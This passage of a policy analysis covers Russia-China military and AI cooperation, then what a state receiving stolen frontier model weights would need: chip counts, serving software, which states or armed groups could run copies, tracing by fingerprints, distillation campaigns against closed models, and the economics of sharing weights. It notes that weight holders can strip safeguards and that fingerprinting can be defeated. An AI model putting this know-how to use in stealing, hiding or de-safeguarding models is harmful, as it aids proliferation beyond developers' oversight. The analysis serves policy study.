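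China's army has also trained Russian soldiers. FDD's *China and Russia Hold Combined Counter-WMD Training* (2026) cites a Reuters report on courses held in 2025, including three weeks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear warfare. Hamilton and Stent say some of the soldiers later fought in Ukraine. Training leaves less evidence than a weapons shipment, so China can help Russia this way without openly giving up its claim to be neutral.

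Hamilton and Stent conclude that China gives Russia enough help to avoid losing the war but not enough to win it decisively. China's foreign minister reportedly told the EU's foreign policy chief that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. But a decisive Russian victory could make Russia less dependent on Chinese help.

### Military AI

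Russian and Chinese officials have discussed military AI. TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI* reports a meeting in Moscow on 20 November 2025 between arms-control officials from the two foreign ministries. They discussed cooperation, including at UN talks on autonomous weapons, but announced no joint project. According to The Decoder, Russia's statement after an earlier meeting in Beijing mentioned military AI, while China's referred only to AI. China may have wanted to avoid publicity. In May 2026 the two countries also discussed how AI affects cybersecurity, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Held a New Round of Bilateral Consultation* (2026).

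Joint Russian-Chinese AI laboratories are still mostly plans. In 2025 Putin ordered the Russian government and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to work with China on AI research. In April 2026 Moscow State University set up a closed AI centre under Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova. Hamilton and Stent report that the centre plans joint laboratories with a Russian-Chinese university in Shenzhen. They expect Russia to seek Chinese knowledge rather than contribute as an equal, and they expect Chinese firms to take any useful skills or designs and then work alone.

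Russia and China hold several military exercises a year and held 11 in 2024. Hamilton and Stent say these exercises have not yet prepared the two countries' forces to operate as one. There is no public evidence that Russia and China have used the exercises to exchange AI models, as the AUKUS partners did in their 2023 drone trial.

Russia's use of Chinese open-weight models is much better documented. Developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download, so Russia can use them without a special agreement with China. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that two Chinese families of models, Qwen and DeepSeek, processed about 35 per cent of the text on a cloud service run by the Russian technology company Yandex in the first half of 2026. Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent. These figures cover businesses, not the armed forces.

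The evidence of military use is less clear. The summary of CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* states that Russian developers adapt Qwen and Western models for military purposes, but the body of the paper says only that the army will "likely" adopt the language models that civilian developers already use. It adds that no certified military system for analysing text is yet in operation. Russian military writers consider this technology still experimental. Volunteers may already be using such models informally, since much of Russia's battlefield software began outside the army.

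Russia is further ahead with computer vision, which lets a drone recognise a target or navigate without a satellite signal. This requires cameras and small processors more than large language models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related parts that Ukraine recovered from Russian drones. American companies made more than half of them and Chinese companies less than 9 per cent. Yet ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* describes Russia's growing reliance on Chinese components for AI in drones.

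The two findings are compatible because CSIS classified parts by where their makers are headquartered, not by who sold them to Russia. For example, Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian drone that can choose its own targets, contains a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia module. China can therefore be essential to Russia's military AI by assembling and selling the hardware, even when the processor is American.

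Russia has far too little computing power to compete with the leading AI developers. Its national strategy aims to increase capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030, according to CSIS. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach that speed in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, though the high-precision arithmetic of scientific computing would require about 15,000. The largest American developers have clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

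This shortage gives Russia a reason to ask China for help but weakens its bargaining position. The US-based Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2025) expected China to want submarine and helicopter technology and military data in return for help with AI. Russia's data from Ukraine could be especially useful to China because China has not fought a major war since 1979. The shortage matters less on the battlefield, where Russia.Post considers Russia's military AI quite competitive.

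### Evidence of distrust

Russian companies have long complained that China copies their weapons. In 2019 Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, counted 500 cases of unauthorised copying abroad over 17 years. It accused China of copying aircraft engines, Sukhoi aircraft and air-defence systems, though it did not attribute all 500 cases to China. Russia had sold China the Su-35 and the S-400 even though it knew China had already turned the Su-27 into a fighter of its own.

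Hart and colleagues found at least 21 cases over two decades in which China used spies or hackers to seek Russian military technology. Most led to charges against only one or two people. Some of the Russians charged may have been innocent, since Russian courts rarely acquit people accused of treason. But hackers linked to the Chinese government have attacked Russian defence companies, and Hamilton and Stent report that these intrusions rose sharply after the invasion of Ukraine. The targets included information on nuclear submarines, drones and electronic warfare. The two governments had agreed in 2009 and 2015 not to launch cyberattacks on each other.

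Hamilton and Stent write that Russian and Chinese hackers share malware, but also that they generally mistrust each other and tend not to work together. Both could be true if the hackers mostly exchange tools that criminals already use widely.

The clearest evidence of Russian distrust is an eight-page FSB planning paper, which the *New York Times* reported on in June 2025. It calls China "the enemy" and describes efforts to stop Chinese spies from obtaining Russian military technology. A cybercrime group obtained the paper, and six Western intelligence agencies judged it genuine, according to SOFX's *FSB Document Shows Russia Secretly Sees China as a Security Threat* (2025). CFR (2025) adds that the FSB set up a programme called Entente-4 to counter Chinese espionage.

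The paper reflects the views of counter-intelligence officers, whose job is to look for spies, and Putin may see China differently. It told the officers to avoid harming relations with China and never to refer publicly to Chinese intelligence as a potential enemy. Russia's leaders evidently tolerate Chinese spying because they need the partnership.

China's caution shows more clearly in its trade. Its companies and banks fear secondary sanctions, penalties the United States imposes on foreigners who do business with those it has sanctioned. After the US Treasury threatened such sanctions, Chinese exports of the most restricted goods to Russia fell steeply in the first half of 2024. Major Chinese state banks also limited or stopped payments from Russia. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Chinese banks are negotiating agreements with sanctioned Russian banks that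 would take effect once the sanctions end. The Chinese banks appear to want Russian business without risking their access to the dollar.

China also withholds technology directly. It refuses to export its methods for separating and refining rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and military electronics. It has also restricted exports of some processors, satellite-navigation chips and Mavic drones, according to Hamilton and Stent.

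### Alliance or guarded exchange

Soong, who studies China for the German institute MERICS, argues that the airborne plans bring the two countries closer to an alliance because the plans would help China invade Taiwan. *Geopolitical Socialism* (Johnson, 2026) describes a broader "institutionalized interdependence" that covers trade, science and security as well as defence. On this view, Russia and China increasingly plan together for a long contest with the United States and can tolerate the friction caused by spying and copying.

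Hamilton and Stent see a partnership of convenience, in which each side takes what it needs and limits its exposure to the other. An article in China Leadership Monitor, an American journal, finds that the two countries are aligned against American power but do not agree on what should replace it.

Much of the evidence fits both views. Russia might train China's paratroopers as a trusted ally, or because it needs money and has few other skills China wants. RUSI suggests that Russian leaders may also hope a war over Taiwan would divide the world economy into blocs and make China depend on Russian raw materials and arms factories.

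A stronger sign of an alliance would be a transfer that the supplier would badly regret if relations collapsed. For example, Russia could share its best methods for making submarines quiet, or live data from its missile-warning network. China could give the Russian army an unpublished frontier model, or many advanced AI chips that its own developers need. Transfers of older equipment are weak evidence of trust, since the Soviet Union supplied plenty of it to China shortly before the two countries fell out.

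It would also be evidence of a closer partnership if China seriously harmed its own interests for Russia's sake, for example by openly sending weapons or telling its largest banks to ignore American sanctions. So far, Chinese banks and companies have often pulled back from dealing with Russia when the United States threatened them. No transfer of either country's best technology has been confirmed either, so the relationship is better described as a guarded exchange for now. But both governments would try hardest to hide the most sensitive transfers.

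The end of the war in Ukraine would provide another test of the partnership. If Russia returned to Western suppliers once sanctions eased, and offered China less military technology, that would suggest it shares technology now because of wartime need. If it kept sharing when it had other choices, the case for a lasting alliance would be much stronger.

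## What a recipient of stolen model weights would need

If China gave Russia an unpublished frontier model, it would mainly be handing over a computer file. Russia could copy the file at almost no cost, but it would need expensive hardware to run the model and far more of it to train a better one.

### From file size to chips

Most developers of closed models do not publish their size, but the Beijing company Moonshot AI does for Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. The model's information page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The file size depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

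file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

This gives 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits and 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Either version fits on a single portable hard drive. Moonshot's published file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026), which is slightly larger than the 4-bit estimate. Its format adds a scaling factor for each small block of parameters and probably stores some parts at higher precision.

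To run at a useful speed, the model must fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. Dividing the file size by each chip's memory gives the minimum number of chips for one copy:

| Version of the model | H100 (80 GB, from 2022) | B200 (192 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, 1.4 TB | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| As published, 1.56 TB | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 bits, 2.8 TB | 35 | 15 | 10 |

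Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight. Eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes free after loading the published file. A user's post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also lists eight B300s as enough. Yotta Labs says running K3 on one server is not realistic, but it assumes chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and eight of those cannot quite hold the file.

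One such server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and costs around half a million dollars. That is less than a single Scud, even at the low prices reported for North Korea's exports.

### Serving many users or agents

The minimum is enough to run one copy of the model for a few users. Each conversation takes extra memory because the model keeps a record of the text so far. If a long task needed 10 gigabytes, the free memory on the B300 server would hold about 70 tasks at once.

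Speed is the other limit. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing time. Kimi K3 reduces that time by using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but all of them must still be in memory. If one server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, and each agent (a copy of the model working through a task by itself) needs 50 a second, the server can run 40 agents. Running 10,000 agents would then take 250 servers, containing 2,000 chips, and about 3.5 megawatts of power.

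Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for commercial use and has not published a minimum, according to the cloud company Northflank. Moonshot itself ran short of computing power. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that within 48 hours of K3's release, demand had almost reached the limit of Moonshot's computers, and the company stopped accepting new individual subscribers. A state that wanted to use a stolen model throughout its army or economy would face the same shortage, but one that wanted help with a single research project would not.

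### What the file lacks

A recipient would also need **serving software**, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. Free programs can already run Kimi K3 because Moonshot published its design, including the number of layers and how they connect. A closed developer keeps those details private. If the supplier had only the weights, the recipient's engineers would have to work out the missing details, and small mistakes could make the model much worse even if it still ran. Good software also gets more output from the same chips. The Hugging Face post describes a test in which adding a small helper model, which predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check, raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

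The **tools around the model** let it search the web, run code and work for hours. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 43.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and 56 per cent with them. But a recipient would not need the developer's own tools. On a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 per cent with Moonshot's agent program and 67.3 per cent with a simple public one.

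**Skilled staff** would be easier to find than they were for Libya's centrifuge programme. Running a model still requires some tacit knowledge, especially across many servers, but many companies run open-weight models and publish guides. Engineers can practise on Kimi K3 before they receive anything secret, and use it to help with the software. A team of perhaps ten good engineers could probably get a stolen model working in weeks if its design documents came with it, but it could take months without them.

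Whoever holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

The file contributes least to **training a successor**. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per active parameter per token of training data. If K3 learned from 20 trillion tokens, its main training run took about:

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Three servers with 24 H100s between them can hold one copy of K3. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need about 40 years to repeat that training run, and 1,000 H100s would need about one year. These estimates leave out failed experiments, later stages of training and data collection. A stolen model can help with some of this by writing code and training examples. But the cost of the most advanced models also keeps rising, by a factor of two to three and a half each year according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward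 and Rogoyski, 2026).

### Which recipients could run a copy

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They conclude that other states can realistically run models on their own computers but cannot train them at the leaders' pace. Public data on the most likely recipients of a stolen model are poor, so the following estimates are rough.

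**Russia** could run hundreds of copies of K3. Indian trade records show that one Mumbai company shipped it 1,111 Dell servers between April and August 2024, each built to hold eight top-end Nvidia or AMD chips. If all of them contained H100s, they could run about 370 copies. Their computing power would also far exceed the 0.073 exaflops that Russia gives as its starting national capacity, though that figure may be older or leave out private companies. In principle, nearly 9,000 H100s in one cluster could repeat K3's main training run in about six weeks. But the servers probably went to many buyers, and Russia would also need the data and the researchers.

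**Iran** could probably run dozens. Its best-known public supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with only about as much computing power as eight or nine H100s, but Iran has long bought restricted electronics through front companies. Power cuts and air strikes would make a large data centre hard to keep running, but a few servers in an ordinary building would be much easier to protect.

**North Korea** could afford the hardware. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and one per cent of that would pay for about 30 servers. Getting the chips into the country would be harder, although its agents have smuggled much bulkier goods. It could also rent computers abroad under a false name, but the owner might notice.

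An **armed group** such as Hezbollah or the Houthis could run one or two copies from a generator. It would probably need its sponsor to supply and set up the servers and replace failed parts. On the assumptions above, two servers would support about 80 agents, which could be enough for a hacking campaign. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 with the best public models of early 2026, though none of those models completed the attack.

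Recipients other than great powers could have enough chips to run a stolen model, but each recipient's supply of chips would determine how widely it could use the model.

### How quickly the lead disappears

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but the advantage it gives shrinks as newer models appear. In the same British tests, the best early-2026 model completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best one 18 months earlier. If the growth was steady, the number doubled about every seven months. 李 reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, gave the same doubling time for the length of tasks AI can carry out.

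On either measure, a stolen model's performance relative to the newest model would halve every seven months, falling to an eighth after 21. The rate is uncertain, and the decline would be faster if AI progress has since sped up. By contrast, the Houthis were still firing a descendant of a 1960s missile at Saudi Arabia in 2017.

A stolen model also gives its recipient an advantage only until open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, catch up with it. Anyone can then download the same abilities. Suppose an open-weight model catches up nine months after the original model's release, the thief gets the weights two months after release, and the recipient needs two more months to get them running. The recipient would then have only five months with abilities that others could not get for free.

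How quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on its use. Hackers using a stolen model would lose their advantage quickly, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. A model that could help engineers design a missile would be just as helpful two years later, even if better models existed by then.

### Tracing a copy

Researchers have several ways to test whether one model comes from another, and some compare the weights directly. Developers start training from random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights, so an altered copy matches its original in ways that a model trained from a different random start does not. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a test that still worked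 after someone had rearranged the weights or retrained individual layers.

An investigator can rarely get the weights of a suspected copy, so other methods use only its answers. A developer can train its model to give an unusual reply to a secret question, then put that question to the suspected copy. Another method needs no planted reply. Models memorize text from late in their training better than earlier text, so a developer that knows the order of its training data can look for the same pattern in the suspected copy's answers. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on more than 40 altered versions of small open models and found strong evidence of a link to the original model in all but six.

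These answer-based methods are less reliable against someone trying to hide a copy. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A state that ran a stolen model only for its own analysts would not need to defeat these schemes, because outsiders could not query the model.

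Public proof would be difficult too. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built one of its models from Alibaba's Qwen, citing statistical similarities in the weights. Huawei denied it, and no independent body settled the matter, even though both companies had published their weights. The victim of a theft would have to show its secret weights to an examiner that other governments trusted.

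Even a perfect fingerprint match would identify only the model's original developer, not the thief or the supplier. If China and Russia both had copies of an American model and one turned up in Iran, investigators could not tell from the fingerprint which of them had passed it on, unless the supplier had altered its copy in a recognisable way. This uncertainty also weakens any threat to punish the supplier.

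### Distillation, the documented route

Distillation is the main documented way companies have obtained the abilities of closed frontier models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen, in a letter that Reuters obtained (AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026)).

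The American government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies wrote that those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development work. They added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. This is well short of an accusation that the government ordered the campaigns, and closer to what Maurer calls sanctioning.

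Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone adapt.

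The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press (2026). In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) knew of no company that had publicly rebutted the specific charges. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures", but also defended distillation as a common practice. It had also issued a denial and defended distillation in the same way when American officials accused Moonshot in July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

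Moonshot had answered that earlier accusation in more detail. On 21 July, Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new design. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, then accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

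Xia's argument makes it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used them in the last stage of training, which can take only days. Fable may also have been available before July. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June after an American export order, and they cite a research note that calls the episode the "Fable precedent".

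The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work looks too strong, at least for K3. If Moonshot had collected 10 billion tokens from American models, they would make up 0.05% of a 20-trillion-token training set. A small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, but it cannot replace the rest. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and strongly criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance, according to 李. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the charge.

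Distillation gives a company less than stolen weights would. In an April memo, Kratsios said that distilled models do not match the originals' full abilities (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). He also argued that companies that rely on distillation will struggle as American developers get better at detecting it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would spoil the data. Legal remedies are weaker because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

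In other ways, a company that distils a model is better placed than a thief. It has to train its own model, so it ends up with engineers who understand the design and can build the next one. It can also share the result openly. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so if the agencies are right about Fable, some of what Moonshot took from Fable is already available to Russia, Iran and anyone else with a suitable server.

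## How copying changes the decision to share

Moonshot gave away K3's weights and still has them. Economists call a good non-rival if someone can use or share it without having less of it. Missiles are rival goods, so North Korea had one fewer Scud for each one it sold. A supplier keeps its full stock when it shares a non-rival good, so its reasons for holding back must come from what others might do with their copies or how they might punish the supplier for sharing.

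| | Cost of another copy | What the supplier gives up | Does use spoil it? | Can the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | About $1 million for a Scud | One missile from its stock | Yes, each launch destroys one | Yes, but it then has one fewer |
| Centrifuge design | Almost nothing, though the machines are expensive | Being one of the few that know it | No | Yes, even before building a machine |
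| Unpublished software flaw | Almost nothing | Part of the time before someone exposes the flaw | Often, because use can lead to a fix | Yes, until most users install the fix |
| Model weights | Almost nothing, though running them takes servers | Being one of the few that have the abilities | No, but newer models overtake it | Yes, with no loss of quality |

The centrifuge design is the closest analogue to a set of model weights, and A.Q. Khan's network was already copying designs as computer files. In 2004, Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data from the Tinners, a Swiss family that worked with Khan. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) reports that the files included designs for warheads smaller and more advanced than the Chinese one Khan sold to Libya. A senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners had the only copies,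 and *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* (Arms Control Association) reports that a copy was said to be on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had seized but could not destroy any copies elsewhere.

Khan's customers still needed much more than files. Libya bought information on his older centrifuge between 1989 and 1991 and felt it was not worth the price, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya still had to order the machines. Albright suggests that the warhead design helped Khan attract buyers for his centrifuges, which cost far more. A supplier of model weights could similarly make its money on servers and installation, but only if the recipient could not easily get them elsewhere.

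### Why resale lowers the price

A supplier that wants money for the file itself risks competition from its own customers, who can resell it. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) analyses this problem with one seller and two buyers. The information is worth 1 to each buyer. Each pair of parties gets chances to trade at random times and splits the gain from a trade equally. If the buyers cannot resell, each pays 1/2 and the seller earns 1 in total.

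Now suppose the buyers can resell, and the first has already bought. The second buyer can get the information from either of two parties. A seller who lets him go may lose the sale to the other one, while he loses only a little time by waiting. The formula that Ali and colleagues derive for the price he pays simplifies to:

price of the second sale = 1 ÷ (2 + *k*)

Here *k* is the rate at which each pair gets chances to trade, divided by the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal. The price is 0.33 if *k* is 1, 0.08 if *k* is 10, and 0.01 if *k* is 100. As trading becomes more frequent, the seller's further income approaches zero.

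If each buyer expects the price to collapse once the other has bought, both prefer to wait, and the first price also falls towards zero. The seller can prevent this by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has bought. The first buyer then pays 1/2, but the second still pays almost nothing. With ten buyers, the seller would earn 5 if resale were impossible, but at most about 1/2 if it were possible. This limit applies when everyone's behaviour depends only on who has the information, not on who has paid in the past.

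Ali and colleagues also describe a "prepay" arrangement that restores the lost income. The seller takes 1/2 in advance from one buyer without giving him the information, then sells it to the other buyer for 1/2. The buyer who prepaid can now get it from either of them for almost nothing. In effect he has paid to go second, which is worth 1/2 because the buyer who goes first has to pay that much. The seller earns 1 in total, the same as if resale were impossible, although nobody has promised not to resell.

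Several assumptions behind these results fit secret deals between states poorly:

- **Everyone can see who has paid and who has the information.** The economists suggest recording prepayments on a public blockchain, which a state selling stolen weights would hardly want to do.
- **Any two parties can trade.** Khan's network made its first offer to Iran in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, and approached Iraq in 1990, after the war had ended. Neither was likely to resell to the other, so a seller could have charged both.
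- **Chances to trade come often.** If weights lose half their relative value every seven months, and each pair of states can make a deal only about once a year, *k* is about 0.8 and the second buyer pays about 0.35. With weekly chances he would pay about 0.02.
- **Buyers know what the information is worth.** Usually a seller cannot prove this without revealing the information, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Weights are easier to sell than designs in this respect, because the seller can let a buyer try the model without handing over the file.

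Prepayment also requires trust that states may lack. Iraq reportedly paid North Korea in advance for missile technology and got nothing. In the economists' arrangement, if the seller cheats one buyer, that buyer can still turn to the other, but Iraq had no other buyer to turn to.

The analysis applies less directly to a supplier that shares for strategic reasons, but resale could reduce its influence in much the same way. A recipient that can get the same weights from someone else owes the first supplier little and has less to fear if it threatens to withhold the next version.

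### When other people's copies do harm

Ali and colleagues leave out the harm that one party suffers when another uses the information. In their analysis, a seller loses only the chance to sell more if the whole world has a copy. But if a state passes on a powerful AI model, hackers may use a copy against its own banks. Buyers may fear the same thing. Ali and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Muto on how such harm can stop buyers from reselling. If it does, the seller keeps more of its pricing power.

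The earlier paper *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller with a single object whose sale harms those who do not get it. In its model, the seller can collect money even from parties that buy nothing, and sometimes earns most by keeping the object. For example, suppose a weapon is worth 10 to one state, but selling it to that state would do 30 worth of harm to its neighbour. The seller can get at most 10 by selling the weapon, but the neighbour would pay up to 30 to prevent the sale.

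Jehiel and colleagues' main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received about $900 million in American aid, partly for dismantling them. Russia reportedly cancelled debts worth about as much. They also cite China, which promised not to sell M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries in return for the United States lifting an embargo on satellite exports.

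A similar deal over weights would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers cut them up, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a file. The payer might therefore prefer yearly instalments that continue only as long as no copy appears elsewhere. A state that stole the weights would also have to admit the theft before it could ask for the money.

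Promises of exclusivity have the same weakness. Selling to only one buyer becomes more profitable when buyers compete with each other, according to *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2023). But a buyer will pay extra for exclusive weights only if it believes the seller will not secretly sell another copy.

### A rule for deciding whether to share

The following rule brings the supplier's gains and losses together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. A supplier that considers one more recipient should share if:

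*B* > *L* + (*q* × *C*) + (*e* × *P*)

- *B* is the benefit of sharing, such as money, a stronger partner or something in exchange.
- *L* is the lost lead, meaning what the supplier loses because this recipient now has the same abilities. It is small for a weak partner with the same enemies and large for a rival.
- *q* is the chance that the recipient leaks the weights to someone the supplier did not choose, and *C* is what that would cost the supplier.
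- *e* is the chance that others discover the transfer, and *P* is the penalty.

A leak could do serious harm because the new holder could widely distribute a version without safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such holders would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

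Discovery of the theft would expose the thief to sanctions and alert the developer, which could then close the route the thief had used. Models become outdated quickly, so losing access to later ones might hurt the thief more than any sanctions would.

Suppose a leak would do the supplier 40 units of harm, and each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others. The first recipient adds 0.1 × 40 = 4.0 units of expected harm. Suppose also that one leak makes the weights available to everyone, so that a second does no further harm. A fifth recipient then adds harm only if none of the first four leaks, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The fifth therefore adds only about 0.66 × 4.0 = 2.6 units. The total risk keeps growing, and the chance of at least one leak reaches 41 per cent with five recipients, but the supplier has less and less reason to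 refuse each new one.

Copying can change the decision to share. Suppose the benefit from each recipient is 5, the lost lead is 1, and the exposure term is 1, from a 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 5. The total loss from sharing with the first recipient is 6.0, so the supplier should refuse. If three others already have the weights, the loss from sharing with a fourth is only about 4.9, so the supplier should accept. On these numbers, the benefits of sharing with seven recipients at once would just exceed the losses, although the benefit of sharing with only one would not.

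The example assumes that every recipient brings the same benefit, which is doubtful. A partner has less reason to be grateful for weights that six others have. Ali and colleagues also show how fast the price can fall after the first sale. If the benefit falls faster than the added risk, the group of recipients stops growing.

The leak term is also sensitive to its assumptions:

| Assumption | First recipient adds | Fifth recipient adds |
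|---|---|---|
| Independent leaks, 10% chance for each recipient | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Less careful recipients, 30% chance for each | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| A 50% chance that the weights get out some other way | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Half of each recipient's risk comes from one event that would leak every copy | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Every added recipient raises each one's chance of leaking by 2 percentage points | 4.0 | 5.1 |
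| Each leak reaches only one more state, so the damage adds up | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Leaks may depend on one another in two opposite ways. If all the recipients run the weights on the same software, a single flaw could expose every copy. Later recipients then add less risk, because whatever exposes their copies would probably expose the earlier ones too. But recipients may also grow careless as more states receive the weights. Each has less reason to guard weights that many others hold, and can more easily leak them on purpose without being identified. In that case, the supplier's restraint should not weaken as the number of recipients grows. The supplier could reduce this danger by marking each copy differently, so that a leaked copy would identify its source.

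A leak does less harm to the supplier as open-weight models catch up with the shared model. If the harm fell from 40 to 10 in nine months, sharing with the first recipient would then add only 1.0 to the expected harm. The benefit of sharing would fall too, but perhaps by less if the partner wanted help with a slow project such as designing a missile. A supplier may therefore prefer to share last year's model, much as the Soviet Union gave China missiles that Soviet forces had retired.

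The rule treats the supplier as a single decision-maker. An official who keeps the payment and leaves the state to deal with the consequences of a leak, as Khan may have done, would share much more readily than a state following the rule.

### Alternatives to handing over the weights

Even if a supplier would gain from handing over the weights, it might gain more from another option. Suppose handing over the weights would bring the supplier benefits of 10 and drawbacks of 9, while letting the partner use the model remotely would bring benefits of 7 and drawbacks of 3. The supplier's net gain would be 1 from handing over the weights and 4 from remote access.

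With hosted access, the partner sends its requests to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can limit the number of requests, refuse some kinds, or cut the partner off at once. A developer that serves its own model can also see almost everything about its users, including what they ask and where they connect from, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute. This makes hosted access attractive to the supplier, but a foreign army that used it to plan operations would reveal its plans to the supplier.

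A partner that comes to depend on hosted access may lose it in a quarrel with the supplier, or in a war that cuts the partner's communications. The supplier also has to provide the computing power, and it cannot use a chip for its own work while that chip is serving the partner. A supplier that is short of chips may therefore prefer to hand over the weights if the partner has chips of its own.

Hosted access does not fully prevent copying, because the partner can distil the model. Three Chinese companies allegedly held 16 million exchanges with Claude, and CNAS cites an estimate that these produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on examples totalling an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per exchange, a partner could collect that much text in roughly 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges. An organisation with 1,000 users who each made 20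 requests a day would reach that number in two to five weeks. Ordinary requests would produce shorter and less useful answers than a planned campaign, but a limit strict enough to rule out distillation would also hinder honest use.

A supplier could give its partner a smaller distilled model instead of the full weights. The partner would still have its own copy, but of a less capable model. Developers already make such models for commercial reasons. The supplier can choose which skills to pass on, such as translation and image analysis but not hacking, although it may not be able to remove a skill completely. After delivery, the supplier has no more control over the smaller model than it would over the full weights. But a leak would do the supplier less harm, and the partner may come back for a better version as the first becomes outdated. If the supplier trained the smaller model from new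 random weights, the model would also be harder to trace to a theft, though its answers might still reveal its origin.

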